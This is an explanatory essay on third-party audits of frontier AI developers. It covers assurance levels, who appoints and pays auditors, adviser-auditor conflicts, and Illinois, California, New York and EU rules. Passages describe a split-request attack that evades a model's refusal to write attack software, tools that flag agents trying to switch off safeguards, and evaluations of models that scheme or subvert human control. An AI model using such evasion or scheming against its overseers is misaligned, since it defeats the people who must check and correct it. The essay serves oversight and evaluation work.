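# Outside audits of AI developers, and whether they build safety skills inside the company

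## What an outside audit of an AI developer is

An outside audit of an AI developer is a check of the company's safety claims and practices by people who do not work for it and who are allowed to see information that the public cannot. Such audits mainly concern frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI models are among the most capable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with more than forty authors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to look for four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, such as for a cyberattack; unintended harm by a model; theft of the model or users' data; and harm that develops from people's interactions with these systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

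Until recently, developers mostly tested their own models and, when they chose to, let small outside groups try them for some days or weeks before release. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, and that OpenAI's chief executive quickly endorsed the idea. By late November, a team of six from Apollo Research, an evaluation group, was set to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. The practical question is what OpenAI will be able to do after the team leaves that it could not do before.

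For an audit to build safety skills inside the company, it would have to increase the developer's internal safety capacity, meaning the people, tools, procedures and authority the developer uses to find and fix safety problems without outside help. The people might include, for instance, an employee who knows enough virology to tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous or just textbook material. A tool might be software that reads the logs of AI agents working inside the company and flags any attempt to switch off a safeguard. A procedure can be as simple as a release checklist with a rule about whom to call when an item fails. Authority is the power to act on the problems found, such as a safety lead's right to hold back a launch that the product team wants. It is the easiest part to forget, and a company without it can employ excellent testers and still release a bad model.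 Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch date holds.

An audit can lead to a repaired fault, better testing inside the company, or public knowledge of the fault, and these results should be counted separately. Suppose an outside tester finds that a model refuses to write a piece of attack software when one user asks for the whole thing, but writes it when several accounts each ask for a harmless-looking part. Engineers add a filter that removes this fault. The company's safety team may also work out why its own tests missed the trick, then build a set of tests for split requests and run them on every later model. The company can then find faults of that kind by itself. Separately, the tester or the company may publish an account, so the public learns that the fault existed.

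Any of these can happen without the others. A company can patch the fault without learning anything general from it, or learn a great deal and tell nobody. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work with the company and give it time to make repairs before they publish, so a reassuring public report may come after many private fixes or after an audit that found little to fix.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

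An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. The developer can use the results to fix problems, then test again, repeating this as needed before deciding on a release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that such results mean much outside the settings of the test.

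Verification is narrower. It checks whether a specific claim is true, for example about how much computing power went into training a model. The work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, shows the difference. In June 2026 METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was an evaluation. A month earlier it had reviewed the section on the dangers of automating research in an Anthropic risk report. That came closer to verification because METR was examining the company's own argument. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders still do far more measuring than verifying, partly because developers have seldom made safety claims specific enough to check.

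Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, done to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier AI, they add that the auditor must be a third party, which excludes a company's internal audit department, and must have deep, secure access to non-public information. They also extend the term "evaluation" to cover measurements of the organisation as well as of its models.

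An audit should cover the whole organisation because a model can pass every test while the company remains unsafe. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. The auditor may have examined the well-behaved flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company. The company may also change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test, so the result no longer describes what customers use. Components that are safe on their own can become unsafe in combination, as when software strings together many steps that each look innocent. Even if the public product is carefully guarded, a thief who steals the model from poorly secured servers can run it without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the models and systems, the computing hardware, and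 how the company makes decisions, and that they frame any finding about one part in relation to the rest.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit that finds no serious problem deserves more confidence if the auditor had a year and broad access inside the company than if they had three weeks and could only query the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs and dates below are their estimates from January 2026. They say the cost estimates have "very high uncertainty" and that most of the dates depend on early investment.

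| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Feasible from | What an auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The company's own test results hold up when others rerun them, and it kept to its release rules for this model |
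| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Every major training run is visible, and the computing records rule out a hidden one above an agreed size |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At level 1 the auditor studies one system, mostly from outside. The company lets the auditor query several versions of the model through an interface, switch off some safety filters, and read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. It also provides a limited set of documents and written statements and makes some key staff available for interview. The auditor runs private tests and does some red-teaming, which means attacking the system to find weaknesses. This is enough to catch dangerous abilities that standard tests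 bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that only skilled prompting reveals. It will also miss anything the company hides, because the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues concede that such a check would not count as an audit in some other fields.

At Level 2, the auditor starts to examine the company as well as the system. The auditor gets a partial view of the model's workings, samples of training and testing logs, release checklists, and records of past decisions and of how the company divides up its computing power. The company also shares its unredacted safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The auditor interviews staff across the safety, security, policy and product teams, reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations, compares written policy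 with what staff actually do, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers get. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not determined fraud, since the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody at the company is actively lying.

Level 3 requires little of that trust. The audit covers everything the company does and runs for years. The auditor can see the full inner workings of every model and reviews large decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Level 4 is meant to work even against a rich and motivated cheat. It requires several independent teams, logs that reveal tampering, physical checks of the computer chips and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

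The paper's recommendation is modest, with level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. As an illustration, it describes these as companies that have, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. One reason is feasibility. Level 1 is the best of existing practice, and the paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among its first examples, but it judges level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 out of reach. Another reason is to match expense to danger, since a mistaken audit of a leading developer could do more harm than a mistaken audit of a company some way behind. Level 2 is the first at which an auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can say something about the company as a whole. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations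 that would carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for them, though this does not affect the argument for looking beyond a single model.

In 2026 some audits have become broader and others more limited. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on non-public information about how those companies use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically reviewing a whole company is a more promising way to assess the risk that models act against their developers' intentions than checking one model at its public release. Such a review has much of the breadth of level 2. Checks at release can fall short even of level 1. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, got four business days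 with OpenAI's Astra model after the two had agreed on five. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, a proper evaluation often needs at least twenty.

The levels grade how far an outsider can rely on a conclusion, not what the company learns. A developer could pass at level 4 without gaining any new skill. Still, the levels bear on what remains when the auditors leave, because from level 2 upwards the auditor needs internal work to inspect. A company with no evaluations of its own has nothing to rerun. At the top of the scale, the assurance depends on the auditors' continued presence.

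### Teacher or substitute

Brundage and colleagues expect outside review to make a company better at its own safety work. They argue that newcomers ask questions a close-knit team has stopped asking, and may have specialist knowledge the team lacks. Staff who know that an auditor will read their records have a reason to keep them properly and to deal with problems early. An auditor who works with several developers can also bring good methods from one to another. As evidence, Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed, and developers' remarks that external review had strengthened their internal evaluations. The fixes show that developers corrected faults, but only the remarks suggest that they learned from the review, and those remarks come from the companies themselves.

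The opposite expectation is that outside review replaces internal work, so the skill stays with the outsiders. On this view, a finance director has little reason to pay for a biology testing team if a good one comes in from outside before every launch. Scale AI, a company that sells testing, made nearly this argument about governments. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, its announcement of its work with the American government's AI safety institute, says that efficient third-party testing spares governments the cost and delay of building their own. This is a sales pitch about public agencies, whose position differs from that of a company testing its own product, but the same saving would tempt a developer too.

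The rules that make an audit trustworthy give another reason to take the worry seriously, because they lead the auditor to withhold part of what the company would need to do the same work alone. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company cannot watch the auditor's tests, a commitment by companies not to keep or train on the test material without consent, and some methods that auditors keep to themselves. They also want a firm line between auditing and consulting. All of this is sensible, because a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them.

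Brundage and colleagues say that auditing complements internal safety practice rather than replacing it. This describes how they want the system to work, not a measured result. Both expectations could prove right within one company. An auditor's requests might lead the company to keep better records and give its safety lead more say, while the knowledge of how to test for biological danger stays with the auditor.

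### Who the auditors are

The best-known auditors are non-profits. METR studies advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on the way to losing control of them. Apollo Research focuses on deception by models, and Transluce on evaluations that examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Commercial firms range from start-ups such as Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, to the large consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is supplying Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Governments also have their own testers, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

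Most outside auditors are tiny next to the companies they examine. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. Its funding has grown faster, from $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 to about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. Vals AI grew from eight people to roughly 30 within the year and raised $40 million. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 staff and the British institute at more than 100 technical staff, with £66 million a year. They guessed that the specialist organisations together employed a few hundred people on frontier AI. The leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

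EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that to do this responsibly, the firm would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Information about one flaw would cost between a sixth and a third of the lowest estimate for a level 1 audit.

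A few hundred outside specialists cannot replace the daily safety work of companies with thousands of employees, but they could take over a small part of it. If one small group knows more about a single hazard than anyone at the developer, as may be the case with biology, the company can come to depend on that group without having decided to.

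## Choosing who appoints and pays the auditor

A developer can depend on a small outside group's skills and still control that group, if it hires the group, pays it and can dismiss it. That control affects how willing the auditor is to report what the company would rather not hear. An auditor who wants to keep a client can usually avoid harsh findings without lying, by testing less where trouble seems likely, accepting a weak explanation for missing records, or calling a failed safeguard an area for improvement. It therefore helps to know who could end the auditor's work after a harsh report, and what they would lose by doing so.

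In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine settings, including aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts, to work out who should audit advanced AI. Drawing on earlier research, they expect an auditor selected by the company to be lenient in the hope of being selected again. An auditor appointed by a public body also wants to be reappointed, but has to do good work to achieve that. These are idealised types, and the study did not measure how well audits worked. It therefore gives a reason to expect leniency but does not show how much of it there is.

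### The developer picks and pays

Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluators, from Accenture's Faculty unit, and pays Accenture directly for their work. On 18 September 2026, it announced that they would red-team its models, test the models' safeguards, and assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend).

Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but this is not an audit fee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the money as being for "building capacity in this area". Accenture describes it more loosely as investment in AI safety, and its press release doesn't give a price for the evaluation work or specify how much would go to Anthropic's own safety staff. Accenture's chief executive said she looked forward to accelerating "the development of embedded evaluators", which suggests that much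 of the new skill could end up at Accenture, leaving Anthropic with better auditors but just as dependent on them.

Accenture also has a stake in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on its AI model, Claude. By the time of the evaluation deal, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A damning report on Claude might therefore put off customers whom Accenture hopes to advise on using it, even if Anthropic took the criticism well. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That makes Accenture less dependent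 on Anthropic, but the same difficulty would arise if it went on to evaluate OpenAI.

Anthropic hired Accenture and can presumably dismiss it, although Accenture's release does not give the length of the contract or the grounds for ending it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic could instead keep Accenture on and give the most sensitive work to someone else.

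Accenture's size gives it some protection, because it could afford to lose the contract. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was about $70 billion. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, which neither company has claimed, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of that revenue. A start-up with thirty staff and one large client might not survive the loss, and its staff would know that as they wrote their report. But the people at Faculty who run the project may still care a great deal about keeping it, even if it makes little difference to their parent company's accounts.

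Anthropic says it is paying for the work directly because it is important and urgent, but concedes that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the company proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework in June. Until such funding exists, Anthropic plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports. That could be informative if a paid and an unpaid evaluator examined the same model and the public could compare their conclusions. If they examined different things, one report might be more favorable only because what it examined was safer.

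On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times quotes their minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
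- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture is a separate listed company and appears to meet the condition on ownership. The joint business group makes it hard to see how Accenture meets the condition on other business. The condition on payment allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the money does not depend on the result, so Anthropic's direct payment would meet it. But even if a contract sets the same fee for good and bad findings, everyone involved may suspect that bad findings will make renewal less likely. The conditions do not settle who decides on renewal.

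### The developer picks, but the evaluator uses its own money

METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic is discussing a trial in which METR would do some embedded evaluation at its own expense. A developer cannot threaten METR's salaries, but it can stop inviting METR to evaluate its models. Gyges (2026), in the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

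Gyges is right about the formal position, but Anthropic would find it embarrassing to revoke METR's access after a critical report, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave METR as his example of an embedded evaluator when he made his pledge. Offering a narrower project next time, or objecting to particular people, would be less conspicuous. In OpenAI's pilot with four outside groups, the company in many cases approves each member of the assessing team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company with that power can keep out a group's toughest investigator and still say that it works with the group. Screening people who will see secret material may be justified for security reasons, but a right to refuse someone on those grounds is much narrower than a right to choose the team.

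An evaluator funded independently of AI developers still has donors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this answers only part of his objection because it doesn't cover investors.

The blogger Kevin Bass has made a more detailed allegation, which Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but says it has not verified. Bass claims that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund organisations that support METR. Moskovitz says that the shares are entirely in his foundation and do not benefit him personally. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass names, wrote that the shares did not literally go there. For such a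 link to soften a report, METR's staff would have to believe that their donors wanted leniency and would punish candour. Bass finds METR's reviews of Anthropic suspiciously positive, but a favourable review and a shared donor do not show that the funding influenced the review.

Friendship between auditors and developers may be a more ordinary problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would usually count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking, and thinks such a rule might force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. The standard is fair, but applying it strictly would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, because they mostly learned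 it in one small community. Accenture has more commercial ties to Anthropic than METR does, but probably fewer personal ones.

### The developer picks from a licensed pool

A licensing body could limit the choice to auditors who meet a standard. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that assessors should have strong security and a record of finding weaknesses in models, and should use approved methods that can change as the technology does. Once agreed standards exist, recognised accreditation bodies would certify assessors against them.

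The developer could still dismiss its auditor and hire another from the list, but the licensing body could strike off an auditor for being too soft. Licensing should therefore deter gross dishonesty and keep out firms that cannot do the work, but it does less to prevent mild leniency. If ten licensed firms are available and one is known for gentle reports, developers have a reason to hire that one, and the other nine have a reason to become gentler. The licensing body would have to compare reports across firms to notice, and it would have little to compare because there are so few AI audits and each covers different systems.

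A short list causes the opposite problem. If a body has licensed only two firms able to test for biological danger, it will hesitate to revoke either licence, since every developer would then depend on the other firm. Strict entry rules could also favour large firms that can afford the paperwork over a fifteen-person specialist group that understands the hazard better. Licensing helps establish an auditor's competence, but it does little to reduce the developer's influence over the auditor.

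### A public body or pooled fund assigns and pays

Someone other than the developer can choose the auditor and pay the fee. The best test of this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their emissions. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published a field experiment on these auditors covering several hundred plants. Plants were randomly assigned either to stay with the old system or to move to a new one, in which each plant's auditor was chosen at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, which the researchers called back-checks.

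Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new system sharply reduced false reports of compliance, and the plants polluted less. Plants were chosen for the new system at random, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the results. But the new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the pool, the random assignment of auditors or the back-checks. Stein and colleagues cite the experiment for the general point that an auditor's independence affects how well auditing works.

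The fall in pollution is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that audits change companies, since the plants acted on the problem once auditors reported more honestly. But fixing a problem need not involve new skill. A plant can cut its emissions by running equipment it already owns, and its engineers may be no better at spotting the next fault.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund for AI that shares some of these features. Their inspiration is the TÜV, a German safety inspection system that began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. Frontier developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the first money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and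 civil society.

They suggest that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used for the top companies, $19 billion to $100 billion, each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They say this is in the same range as the average audit fees of large American listed companies. Even the lower figure would probably cover a year of auditing at level 3. The fund would grow as developers build more.

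No single developer could then dismiss an auditor for a harsh report, and the auditor's next job would depend on the fund's opinion of the work. Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. The main weakness is that the fund they describe relies on voluntary contributions, so developers who disliked its assessors could together let it shrink. A compulsory levy, or several years' contributions paid in advance, would make that harder.

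An AI scheme could copy the fixed fee and the central pool with little change. It could also copy the back-checks by having a second team repeat a sample of the first team's tests. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model and its records, and give the second team the same access. This would catch invented or careless test results, but it would help less with broader judgements, such as whether a company would really delay a launch for safety reasons. Two competent auditors can read the same interviews and reasonably disagree about that, whereas two inspectors in Gujarat could measure the same chimney and compare their readings with a legal limit.

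The biggest problem for random assignment is the small number of auditors and developers. Suppose four developers need a biology audit and three groups in the world can do it. One group already advises two of the developers and another has no free staff, so the draw for those two developers has only one possible result. The same few auditors and developers will also keep meeting, and an auditor who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whoever pays the fee. If the fund finds that an auditor has done poor work, it may have nobody else to send. Back-checks are also less effective when the checker and the first auditor are old colleagues or expect to swap roles next year.

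When there are few auditors, one auditor's mistakes can also affect many developers. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations by one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. A central fund could pay new groups to learn the work before anyone needs them. This would be slow and look wasteful in the early years, but without it there would be too few auditors for randomly assigning them to AI developers to make much difference.

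### Government staff do the work

The government pays its own testers, so a developer cannot fire them or offer them more paid work, the usual reward for leniency. Their candour depends instead on the ministry that employs them. A ministry that wants the developer's investment, or uses its products, might prefer to raise problems privately rather than publish a report.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies become directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those in which the tester sees some or all of the model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight would examine governance and security, and run tests that only require sending questions to the model. They base this division on the possible harm to outsiders, the sensitivity of the information and the difficulty of checking a developer's claims. In their nine cases, public bodies tended to take more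 control of auditing where these problems were serious. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public and company staff both collect evidence, but public bodies judge it.

This pattern does not prove that the public auditors did a better job. Stein and colleagues assume that a system works well when the type of auditor suits the risks, and they say they did not establish cause and effect. Their argument does suit an industry with few companies. A public body hires slowly and cannot easily expand for a sudden rush of audits, but this matters less with five developers than with five thousand. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff. The British institute shows that a government can recruit a good part of that number.

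A company cannot dismiss government auditors, but it can refuse to let them in where access is voluntary. ITPro has also reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, the first time the institute had been left out of testing before an Anthropic release. A legal right of access would prevent such refusals, and would do more for the auditors' independence than a public salary does.

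### When the auditor also gives advice

Suppose an auditor finds that split requests get past a company's model, and the company asks them to design a filter against such requests and tests to show that the filter works. When the auditor returns a year later to judge the company's safeguards, they have to judge their own filter with their own tests. They will probably overlook anything they missed when they designed it. If they do notice a flaw, they have to tell the company, and perhaps the public, that their advice was bad. Accountants call this a self-review threat. It can affect even an unpaid, honest auditor, because it comes from having helped design the safeguards under review.

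An auditor's conflict of interest gets worse when it also earns consulting fees from the company it audits. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. They say Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client, and that Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. A pooled audit fee would not by itself have prevented this, because Enron would still have paid Andersen for consulting. Having a public body appoint the auditor is not enough either. Stein and colleagues observe that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work.

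The pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* shows how easily the roles of adviser and auditor mix. Apollo Research is to assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert human control. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the pilot builds on earlier joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. That work is one reason to choose Apollo, since its staff already know where those methods are weak. But if they helped OpenAI improve the methods, they would now be assessing the results of their own suggestions. Stress-testing alone is much less of a problem, because a tester who only looks for faults is not later judging methods they helped design.

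Transluce, another group in the pilot, could gradually end up in the same position. According to thezvi, it is examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and looking for gaps, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027. If OpenAI fills the gaps as Transluce suggests, the follow-up will partly assess Transluce's own ideas. A different group could do the second review, but it would need weeks to learn what Transluce already knows.

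Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is closer to an adviser than an auditor from the start. It will monitor training runs and help debug them, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. Of the four projects, it may also be the most likely to teach OpenAI's staff something, because they will see the faults as Goodfire finds them and work on fixing them. It would be sensible to describe this work as help and have someone else judge whether the training runs were safe.

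It is hard to both audit a company and build its skills. The auditor who finds a weakness usually understands it best and could teach the staff the most about it. But the more the auditor shapes the fix, the less anyone should rely on the auditor's later approval of it. Accenture's evaluators will face the same problem, since Accenture says they will work alongside Anthropic's internal teams.

An auditor can safely explain what failed, under which conditions, and how to reproduce the failure. That is often enough for a strong internal team to work out a remedy on its own. A weaker team will want the auditor to choose the remedy, write the tests and perhaps run them, and the company then needs a separate adviser. Large companies in other industries can hire one firm to advise and another to audit. In AI, there may be only two or three groups that understand a particular hazard, so each one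 a developer hires as an adviser leaves one fewer that can credibly audit it.

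## Checking what laws and public pledges require

From 2028, the largest AI developers operating in Illinois will have to hire an outside auditor every year. Illinois is the first American state with such a law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York only make developers disclose how they manage severe risks, while the European Union can send in its own experts when it has cause. A bill in Congress would go further than any of these laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies have also made promises that no regulator enforces.

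The American laws centre on a safety framework, which is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and responding to them. The laws apply to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, or operations.

| Law or pledge | Who must undergo outside review | Start and frequency | Who chooses the reviewer | What qualifies or disqualifies a reviewer | Who receives the results | What the developer must build itself |
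|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028, then yearly | Developer | Needs proven competence; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Public and state officials, with redactions | Governance and incident procedures, a channel for staff concerns; no staffing rule |
| California SB 53 | Nobody; developers of the same size must disclose any use of outsiders | Disclosure since January 2026 | Developer, if it uses one | No rule | Public learns how far outsiders took part | Much the same as Illinois |
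| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; the scheme is voluntary | From 1 January 2027 | Developer, if it uses one | State standards on expertise, methods and independence | No compulsory audit to report | Nothing beyond SB 53 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Disclosure from 1 January 2027 | Developer, if it uses one | No rule | State and public receive the disclosures | Governance and incident procedures |
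| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Since August 2026, when the European Commission sees cause | Commission | Expertise and independence from AI providers | Commission | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reporting, security |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it and have such models | With each new model, subject to two exceptions | Developer | Adequate qualifications and independence | Commission's AI Office | Clear responsibilities, with enough staff, money and computing power |
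| FRONTIER Act bill: compliance audit | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Within a year of enactment, then yearly | Developer | Same as Illinois | Public and officials, with redactions | Governance procedures that meet federal minimums |
| FRONTIER Act bill: licensed assessment | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | At least every six months, once licensed bodies exist | Developer, from licensed bodies | Federal licence and independence from the AI industry | Federal officials in full; public with redactions | A written response to each set of recommended corrections |
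| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Both companies, by their own promise | Since September 2026 | Developer, so far | No binding rule | No binding rule | No binding rule |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Since September 2026 | No binding rule | No binding rule | No binding rule | Internal controls and a board committee, by promise only |

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

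The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts the total revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so a company with few customers in Illinois can still qualify. A company that passes the revenue threshold after the start date has 90 days to hire an auditor.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. One rule requires the company to follow its own framework, so much of the audit depends on what the company chose to write. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but the Act sets no minimum standard for most of them. Suppose one developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, while another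 promises only to consider such tests. If both skip the tests, the auditor will report that the first broke its promise, but may find nothing to report about the second.

This resembles part of a level 2 audit, except that an Illinois auditor does not have to rerun any of the company's tests.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists. The audit must also follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have far more experience with these standards than the small groups that test AI models. A joint team might satisfy both requirements better than either kind of firm alone.

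The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't define "financial interest." This would plainly cover an auditor that owned shares in the developer. It's less clear whether the ban would cover Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, which need not involve any shares. The developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The developer chooses the auditor each year, and the Act has no rule against replacing one that was too strict.

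The auditor's report must explain any serious departures from the rules and recommend ways to improve the company's compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has named senior people to run them and given those people real power. This assessment is the part of the Act most likely to strengthen internal safety capacity. If a safety lead can only raise concerns while the product team decides every launch, the auditor should report it. The company must publish the report, subject to redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A safety lead who has been asking for the right to delay launches could cite the report when asking again.

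The company doesn't have to follow the recommendations, however, and the Act sets no minimum number of safety staff and requires no training. It does require each large developer to run an anonymous channel through which safety staff can report serious dangers or breaches of the Act. The developer must update the person who raised the concern every month. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This gives directors regular information from their own staff, which an annual audit cannot provide.

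The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to hire an auditor, and up to $3 million for each later one. A first fine might cost less than a level 2 audit. Most companies would still rather not be sued, but the fine itself gives them little reason to buy an expensive audit when a cheap one would comply.

### California and New York require disclosure

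Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must explain how it uses outsiders to assess severe risks. When it releases a new model, it must also state how much outside evaluators were involved, though it could truthfully answer that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

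An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required a yearly independent audit, but the amended law does not. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies Illinois's annual outside audit requirement as a notable difference from the other two states' laws.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on who may do such work, CIO Dive reported. One of them, SB 813, provides for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary and says it will include requirements on expertise, methods and independence. According to an article on the senator's website, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a state agency must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028.

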